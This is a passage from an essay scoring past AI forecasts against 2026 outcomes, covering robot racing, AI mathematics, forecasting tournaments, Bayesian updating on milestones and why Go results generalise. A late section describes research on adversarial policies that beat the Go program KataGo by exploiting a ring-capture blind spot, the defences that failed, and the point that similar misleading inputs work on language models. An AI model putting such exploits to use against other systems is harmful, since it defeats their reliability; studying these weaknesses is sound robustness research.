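### The ten-year forecasts that fell due in 2026

The 2016 respondents who gave probabilities first estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years. Those ten-year periods ended in May and June 2026. Neither of the 2023 scorings used these forecasts.

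One of the milestones was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that a robot made by the phone company Honor ran 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in a race on 19 April 2026. The human record was about 57 minutes. At the robot's average pace, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run it.

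The robot steered itself, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), and a remote-controlled robot of the same type was even faster. But Scientific American (2026) reports that the self-steering robot hit a barricade, fell over and had to wait for its handlers to stand it up. A strict judge might object to that, but the milestone requires only a quarter of the half-marathon distance, so the robot probably met it.

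The table gives the median ten-year probabilities that AI Impacts published for 12 of the 32 tasks, with the most reasonable ruling for each. "Not shown" means there seems to be no public demonstration, and counts as unmet in the last column.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Status by June 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 90% | Not shown; disputed, because it may be feasible | 0.81 |
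| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 70% | Not shown; disputed, because it may be feasible | 0.49 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Met in 2019 (Alexander) | 0.09 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 65% | Met in 2022 (Alexander) | 0.12 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 55% | Not shown | 0.30 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | Unmet in 2023 (Levermore); probably met since | 0.25 |
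| Write simple Python programs | 50% | Met in 2021 (Alexander); disputed | 0.25 |
| Win a 5 km city race | 30% | Probably met in April 2026 | 0.49 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 25% | Met by 2023 (Alexander) | 0.56 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 5% | Almost certainly met | 0.90 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 5% | Probably met; disputed | 0.90 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 1% | Not shown | 0.00 |

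On these rulings the Brier score is 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But three of the rulings are debatable. If we ruled instead that AI could have beaten the best players at Angry Birds and StarCraft, and that it had not met the theorem milestone, the score would be 0.26. So whether the forecasts look terrible or merely uninformative depends on how we interpret "feasible" and "autonomously".

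These 12 tasks are not a random sample either, since they include the most extreme forecasts. The ten-year probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 13, which is the number of tasks the researchers expected AI to achieve in that time. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved 11 by 2023, and the table adds four more (translation, the race, the Putnam and publishable theorems), for a total of at least 15. This is only slightly more than the researchers expected, even though they were badly wrong about several individual tasks.

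### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. The Putnam is a very difficult annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and the researchers gave AI a 5% chance of matching its best entrants by 2026. The most relevant evidence is from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of her own forecasts, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores there in July 2026. The Putnam requires some university mathematics, but AI was also solving research problems by then, so a leading laboratory could very likely have matched the best undergraduates.

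The other milestone was for AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Whether AI has met it depends on each part of that wording.

AI can certainly prove theorems that are good enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The proof came five months after the ten-year deadline, but it still counts as evidence because the question was what a laboratory could do within a year.

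The "routinely" requirement also looks satisfied. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Many of the results would not get into a top journal, but if even one in ten did, that would be far more than any mathematician publishes in a year.

It is less clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found "autonomously", because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Clearer examples of autonomous work come from the summer, when AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions and proof-checking software confirmed them.

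The last condition, generating the theorems, gets the least attention. Proving a famous conjecture can't show that AI meets it, because a person chose what to prove. The AI does have to think of many intermediate results for a long proof, but that is different from choosing a new theorem that other mathematicians will find interesting. A laboratory could probably build a system that does this within a year, so the milestone is probably met, though someone who insists on a demonstration could reasonably disagree.

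A similar dispute arose over a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 the blogger gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue would accept by the end of the year. In August she announced that AI had effectively done so. Several people objected that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper, and she then called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The 2016 milestone avoids this objection because it requires publishable theorems, not a readable paper.

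#### Forecasts that stayed too late

The two question wordings in the 2016 survey often produced very different forecasts, but the forecasts for mathematics agreed. Respondents who were asked to name years gave publishable theorems a 10% chance within ten years and the Putnam a 10% chance within 15, so the wording can't explain this error.

Later forecasters did little better. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years. They expected it to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or by 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved in 2026, 24 years earlier. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave an even later date, 2054.

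LEAP's experts came closer. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only about 4% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, so his Brier score is 0.86. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the wave of results. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

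The predicted order of the milestones was also wrong. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, but in August 2026 Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor.

### Which way the errors run

Levermore observed in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Later results mostly strengthen that pattern. Five of Alexander's six early milestones involved language, speech or programming. The forecasts for mathematics were also too late, by a much larger margin.

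Researchers were most overconfident about games. In 2016 DeepMind had just won at Go, and they may have assumed that it and its rivals would keep working through other games. Laboratories turned to language models instead. If that is why the game milestones are unmet, the researchers' forecasts of what was feasible may have been sound, and their mistake was about what laboratories would choose to do, which they had been asked in the survey to ignore.

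The robotics results are mixed. A robot can now outrun people, which the researchers thought unlikely by 2026. They thought it slightly more likely than not that a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by then, but this still hadn't happened in November 2026, when Ege Erdil expected it within about a year. Running is a single, repetitive skill, whereas folding laundry involves handling clothes that are each crumpled differently.

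These errors partly cancel, so the researchers predicted the total number of milestones fairly well. That doesn't much help someone who wants to know about a particular field.

#### What a dozen outcomes can show

The table is not enough evidence to conclude that the researchers are badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it takes many events to measure. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 12 independent events a 50% chance each, six will happen on average, but the number will be anywhere from three to nine 96% of the time.

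The milestones are also far from independent. ChatGPT met five at once, and the advances that let AI prove theorems also helped it with contest problems. If each pair of *n* outcomes has a correlation of *r*, together they provide about as much information on the average success rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent outcomes. For 12 outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, that is fewer than three.

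For example, the two mathematics milestones each had a forecast probability of 5%. If they were independent, the chance of both happening would be 1 in 400, and seeing both happen would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. If the same breakthrough was bound to achieve both or neither, the chance would be 1 in 20. That is still surprising, but events with a 5% chance should happen occasionally.

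### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

More recent forecasts have clearer questions and allow comparisons between groups. The broadest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of those questions, 38 had been resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

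Four of them were about AI's scores on tests, and both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
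| Gold-medal standard at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly better on AI, yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that superforecasters are more sceptical of new technology in general, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate. For example, hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

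Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

#### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

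Forecasters have continued to expect slower progress than the recent trend. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

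The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double only about every seven months. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, as some trend modellers did, they would have forecast about 6.4 hours. The panel also expected the 80% horizon to take much longer to reach eight hours, with a median date of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Naam's conversion from other test scores suggests that AI had passed eight hours by September 2026. Todd is more cautious and described his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year as on track.

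Todd finds the same pattern on other measures. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

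Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong units. A rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%.

His comparison is limited because he chose which measures to include, and the result supports his 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also reports forecasts that don't fit the pattern. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

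People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines, forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a test of cybersecurity skills (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 81%). Despite their short timelines, they also underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when it reached about $30 billion.

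#### The company leaders

AI company leaders mostly make forecasts in interviews and essays and rarely attach a probability, so most of their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By September 2026 it had resolved five prominent predictions and ruled that four had failed. Three of those four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

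The two accounts are compatible because the website counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure, the same as one that never comes true. It also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. But five predictions are far too few to establish a track record, and "join the workforce" is vague enough that Altman could dispute the website's verdict.

#### Accuracy and long-range views

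In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their forecasts of long-term risks, including those from AI, were all close to zero. Their track records therefore do little to help settle the argument about timelines.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01.

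## What reaching a milestone says about human-level AI

When AI reaches a milestone early, people often conclude that human-level AI will come early too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts expected the milestone to take much longer.
2. AI reached it early.
3. The experts' error carries over to their other forecasts, so they are too pessimistic about AI in general.
4. Human-level AI will therefore arrive sooner than they say.

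The first step is only partly true for Go, because some forecasters expected success by 2020. But even if every expert had been wrong about Go, they might still be right about human-level AI.

An error in forecasting a milestone suggests a similar error in forecasts of human-level AI only if the same cause affects both. Rémi Coulom's forecast for Go was too late partly because he was judging a field of small teams. In May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, Karnofsky (2016) worried in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that experts were making a similar mistake about advanced AI, by extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the researchers and money then pouring into the field. If they were, their forecasts for advanced AI would also be too late.

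But Karnofsky also gave reasons why the same experts might be too optimistic. Enthusiasts may be more likely to answer surveys, and researchers may underestimate the problems in fields they don't know. He thought the experts' forecasts could be far off in either direction, so he relied mainly on long discussions with a few AI researchers about recent progress. He concluded that there was at least a 10% chance, within 20 years, of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

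Past surveys suggest that forecasting errors carry over within a field more than between fields. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about video games. For the 2022 survey, Alexander estimates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks and the actual order. When researchers rank tasks this poorly, an early success may just mean that they misjudged that one task.

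The last step has a further problem if "human-level" means HLMI, which arrives only when machines overtake people at the last remaining task. Go was unlikely to be that task. A long run of early successes is therefore compatible with a late date for HLMI, unless those successes are also evidence about the hardest tasks.

### How far an early win should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow. She thinks an early win at Go has a 40% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Bayes' rule says that when the win happens, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of those two chances:

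(30 / 70) × (40 / 20) = 0.857

Odds of 0.857 correspond to a probability of 0.857 / 1.857, or 46%.

She then learns that the win depended heavily on unusually high spending. A company could have bought an early win even if progress were slow, so she raises her probability of an early win in that case from 20% to 33%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and her probability of fast progress is now only 34%.

The table shows how other events would change her view if she started from 30% each time. All the numbers are invented.

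| Event | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Ratio | New probability of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early win at Go | 40% | 20% | 2 | 46% |
| Early win that owed much to spending | 40% | 33% | 1.2 | 34% |
| No early win | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 24% |
| Astonishing event that both views thought unlikely | 1% | 1% | 1 | 30% |
| Self-driving cars miss a deadline | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 22% |

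A milestone should change a forecast of AI timelines only to the extent that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress gave it different odds. If it surprised both groups equally, the forecast should stay the same, however impressive the achievement.

Even raising the probability of fast progress from 30% to 46% has a modest effect on a timeline. Suppose the forecaster gives HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2040 rises from 28% before the win to 38% after it, or to only 30% if she allows for the spending.

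The table also shows that if she counts an early win as evidence for fast progress, she has to count the lack of one as evidence against it. If an early win would raise her probability to 46%, the lack of one should lower it to 24%. She gives an early win a 26% chance, and the average of 46% and 24%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 30% she started with.

### Whether the methods carry over

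An AI might master a task using a method that is useless for anything else. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but its builders had relied heavily on expert knowledge of chess. Its victory was therefore weak evidence about progress at other tasks.

In March 2016 it was unclear whether AlphaGo was different. Brundage was unusual in saying beforehand how results should change people's minds. He said that if AlphaGo beat Lee, people should be more confident that its kind of learning improves with more computing power. They should be more confident that the methods were general if either a program reached the same level through self-play alone or similar networks became superhuman at other games.

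AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and its successor AlphaZero used the same approach to master chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero then learned these games and Atari video games without being given the rules. Companies now train language models in two stages that resemble the original AlphaGo's training, first on human examples and then by reinforcement learning. The resemblance is loose because most language models don't use anything like AlphaGo's tree search.

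The methods behind AlphaGo turned out to be more useful than a sceptic in 2016 might have expected, but most of the evidence for this came from later programs. Nobody could have told from the match against Lee Sedol alone whether those methods were general or, like Deep Blue's, narrow.

Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines. People need years to become strong at Go and minutes to learn to fold a shirt, yet AI mastered Go first. This makes it risky to rank milestones by how clever a person would have to be to reach them. Difficulty for people is still a useful guide within one kind of work, such as the software tasks in METR's tests. An early success at a hard programming task is some evidence about other programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about plumbing.

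### The argument from missed milestones

Sceptics use the same argument in reverse. Many companies expected self-driving cars to be common by about 2020, which was far too optimistic. On this view, people who expect human-level AI soon are making the same mistake. In a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) describes a general form of the argument, that repeated past hype about AI is a reason to discount forecasts today.

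This argument also depends on why the forecasts were wrong. A self-driving car has to deal safely with rare and dangerous situations, and it needs permission to be on the road. Someone who underestimated these obstacles may also be too optimistic about robot surgeons. But the error doesn't carry over to mathematics, where an AI can fail 99 times if a computer can recognise the correct proof on the 100th attempt.

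The companies were also largely forecasting when they would sell cars or offer rides, whereas HLMI is about what machines could do. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. A delay of some years is a reason to forecast a later date, but it isn't evidence that the milestone was impossible.

In the table, a missed deadline for self-driving cars lowers the probability of fast progress from 30% to 22%, while the early win at Go raises it from 30% to 46%. People who mention only one of these events would give one of those two estimates. Someone who counts both should multiply the two ratios, which gives 1.33 and a probability of 36%. This assumes that the two events are independent once we know whether progress is fast.

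Alexander complains that each side assumes the other is biased, then uses the poor record of AI forecasts as a reason to move the date in the direction it already favoured. He argues that the forecasters have usually thought about these biases too, so a reader's quick correction will probably make the forecast worse. His argument is too strong where a group's errors have a known direction, as with mathematics, but it is a good objection to correcting every AI forecast because of one famous mistake.

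### Which milestones people count

People remember milestones that surprised them. AlphaGo's victory made news around the world, but nobody reports each year that AI still hasn't beaten the best Angry Birds players.

Suppose Go was one of four milestones, each with the chances in the table, and the other three did not arrive early. The combined ratio is 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.84, so the forecaster should end up at 27%, slightly below where she started. If she remembered only Go, she would end up at 46%.

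The best protection against selective memory is a list written in advance, such as the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. AI has achieved only slightly more of them than the researchers expected, so the list as a whole is weak evidence that experts are generally too pessimistic. But selective memory can't explain the errors about mathematics, because those forecasts were on the list too.

#### Several successes with one cause

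ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once. If the forecaster treated each as a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, she would multiply her odds by 32 and become 93% confident of fast progress. But if all five depended on the same advance, so that either all or none would be met, she has only one piece of evidence and should be 46% confident.

She should probably go somewhat higher than that, because a single system met all five. People who think each task needs its own method would have considered this very unlikely. The forecaster should therefore compare how likely such a system was under each view. If the ratio of those likelihoods is 5, her new probability is 68%.

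Language models can do a wider range of tasks than Go programs could, which is the best reason to think they are stronger evidence about human-level AI. One language model can write essays, answer factual questions and program, and its developers did not have to build a separate model for each task. AlphaGo could only play Go, and its developers had to train a new network for each new game.

#### Criteria that change after a success

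After AI masters a task, people often decide that the task didn't require much intelligence after all. If they do this every time, no milestone can change their minds.

People are sometimes right to discount a milestone after AI reaches it. Before AlphaGo, it was reasonable to suspect that a program would need some broader understanding to beat the best Go players. AlphaGo showed that it didn't, which was a discovery about Go as well as about AI. A forecaster should therefore lower her estimate of what the next board game would show, but she shouldn't pretend that she had expected AlphaGo all along.

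Criteria can also become easier to meet. Alexander reports that between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040. By his count, about one and a half of her four reasons were that language models had impressed her more than she expected. Another was that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Someone who saw only the two dates might wrongly attribute the whole 12-year change to surprising AI progress.

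### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat it that doesn't depend on playing Go well. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. This took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

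The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary.

It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often the estimate collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

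People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack works against several other programs, including FineArt.

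No set of Elo ratings, which people use to compare Go programs, can fit these results. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so it should be rated far above KataGo. But amateurs beat the adversary, so it should also be rated below them, and KataGo is far above those amateurs.

#### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but new ones soon got through. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

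- **Training on examples of the attack.** *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. When KataGo searched 16 times as many positions, the attacker won 27%.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers at moderate search settings. A new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of games at one of these settings.
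- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network. It had the same weakness.

The defences did make some attacks less reliable and take more computing power, so a much larger effort to defend KataGo might eventually succeed. But novices can learn to defend against the ring trick from a short explanation, while KataGo still couldn't do so reliably after training on a great many examples.

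In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings of stones rarely appear when the program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. Its skill in ordinary fights doesn't transfer to them. The number of possible ring positions is also huge, so fixing a few leaves many others.

#### What the Go milestone established

AlphaGo's victory showed that a program could beat the best players when they played normally. The attacks on KataGo don't change that, because nobody used such a trick in 2016, and a program doesn't have to be unbeatable to meet a milestone about beating the best players in a match.

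A recent match supports this. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). But Shin had a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. He won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, both less than the head start, so he would probably have lost both on equal terms.

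The victory did not establish that programs understand Go better than people in every position, though many people had assumed they do. This assumption matters for human-level AI. A program that is better on average can replace a person in work where occasional blunders do little harm. In computer security, however, an attacker will look for the rare situation in which the AI fails and exploit it repeatedly.

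People have blind spots too, which con artists and magicians exploit, but a strong player who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so the same trick keeps working until its developer trains a new version. An AI that learned from its losses might not have this problem, so the KataGo results are evidence about programs trained by self-play more than about AI in general. But Tseng and colleagues note that inputs designed to mislead an AI also work against image classifiers and language models.

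The attacks on KataGo should have little effect on how the forecaster weighs her two views of AI progress, because neither view implies much about whether a Go program has blind spots. But the attacks should affect what she thinks a "superhuman" result means, and make her more cautious about forecasts of milestones that require near-perfect reliability.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Was a 13-year shift a reasonable response?

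The shift was probably a real change of opinion. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who had named years and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. They had invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others.

The shift looks smaller in probabilities than in years. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, while the 2023 curve reached 50% in 2047. A straight line between the two 2022 points gives 33% for 2047, though the real curve was probably somewhat higher, perhaps up to 40%. Moving from 33% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and moving from 40% takes a ratio of 1.5.

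It seems reasonable to think that the events of that year were one and a half to two times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2047 as they were if it isn't, because ChatGPT had shown the sort of generality that people who expected HLMI later might have doubted.

The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. The 50% dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. This is roughly what we would expect, because the tasks were much closer to begin with. The wait for HLMI shrank from 37 years to 24, or by 35%. If the wait for a task shrank from six years by the same proportion, its date would move from 2028 to about 2027. However, only 21 of the tasks moved earlier, and the 11 that moved later don't fit this explanation so well.

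#### Evidence or attention

The timing of the 13-year shift is harder to defend than its size. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, even though language models had improved greatly. Many of the 2022 respondents also didn't seem to know what AI could already do. Part of the shift was probably a delayed response to progress that respondents noticed only after ChatGPT came out.

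Forecasters on Metaculus revised their forecasts at different times. Alexander describes a question about when a fairly undemanding form of general AI would arrive. The forecast date moved from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020. It then moved later again, before becoming much earlier around April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger model, PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the forecast.

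People who followed AI closely may have barely reacted to ChatGPT because they already expected something like it. If so, they were right not to change their views much. The surveyed researchers had not expected it, so it gave them much more new information. But the Metaculus forecasters also seem to have changed their forecasts at the wrong times. Alexander thinks they overreacted to GPT-3, reversed most of that change for no clear reason, and then reacted strongly to papers that mostly confirmed what people already believed.

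Alexander quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation that dramatic events make people revisit and discuss their timelines. They may then change their forecasts because of arguments they could have considered a year earlier. Such a change can improve a forecast, but its size doesn't measure how much evidence the event itself provided.

In both surveys, the median respondent gave about an even chance that a particular argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The researchers seem to have concluded that HLMI was closer without changing their minds about what would happen afterwards.

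### What makes a milestone informative

How informative a milestone is depends on which views one is trying to decide between. If robots soon fold laundry as fast as people, as Ege Erdil expects, many people will be impressed, but the achievement would do almost nothing to settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, so he presumably wouldn't be surprised either. The achievement would be much more informative for someone who thinks robots are decades away from doing housework.

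A good milestone is also hard to reach in ways that reveal little about a system's abilities. Its conditions could limit spending and training data, or at least require developers to report them. If the milestone is meant to show general ability, someone other than the developers should choose the tasks after the system is finished. If it is meant to show reliability, people should have time and money to look for weaknesses. Players, including professionals, had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness until they trained a program to search for one.

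For example, suppose the milestone is for one AI system to learn ten unfamiliar office jobs by 2028, with the same training a new employee would get for each. Independent judges would choose the jobs at the last moment. A forecaster might give the system a 50% chance of success if AI progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. If she started with a 30% probability of fast progress, success would raise that probability to 81%, and failure would lower it to 18%.
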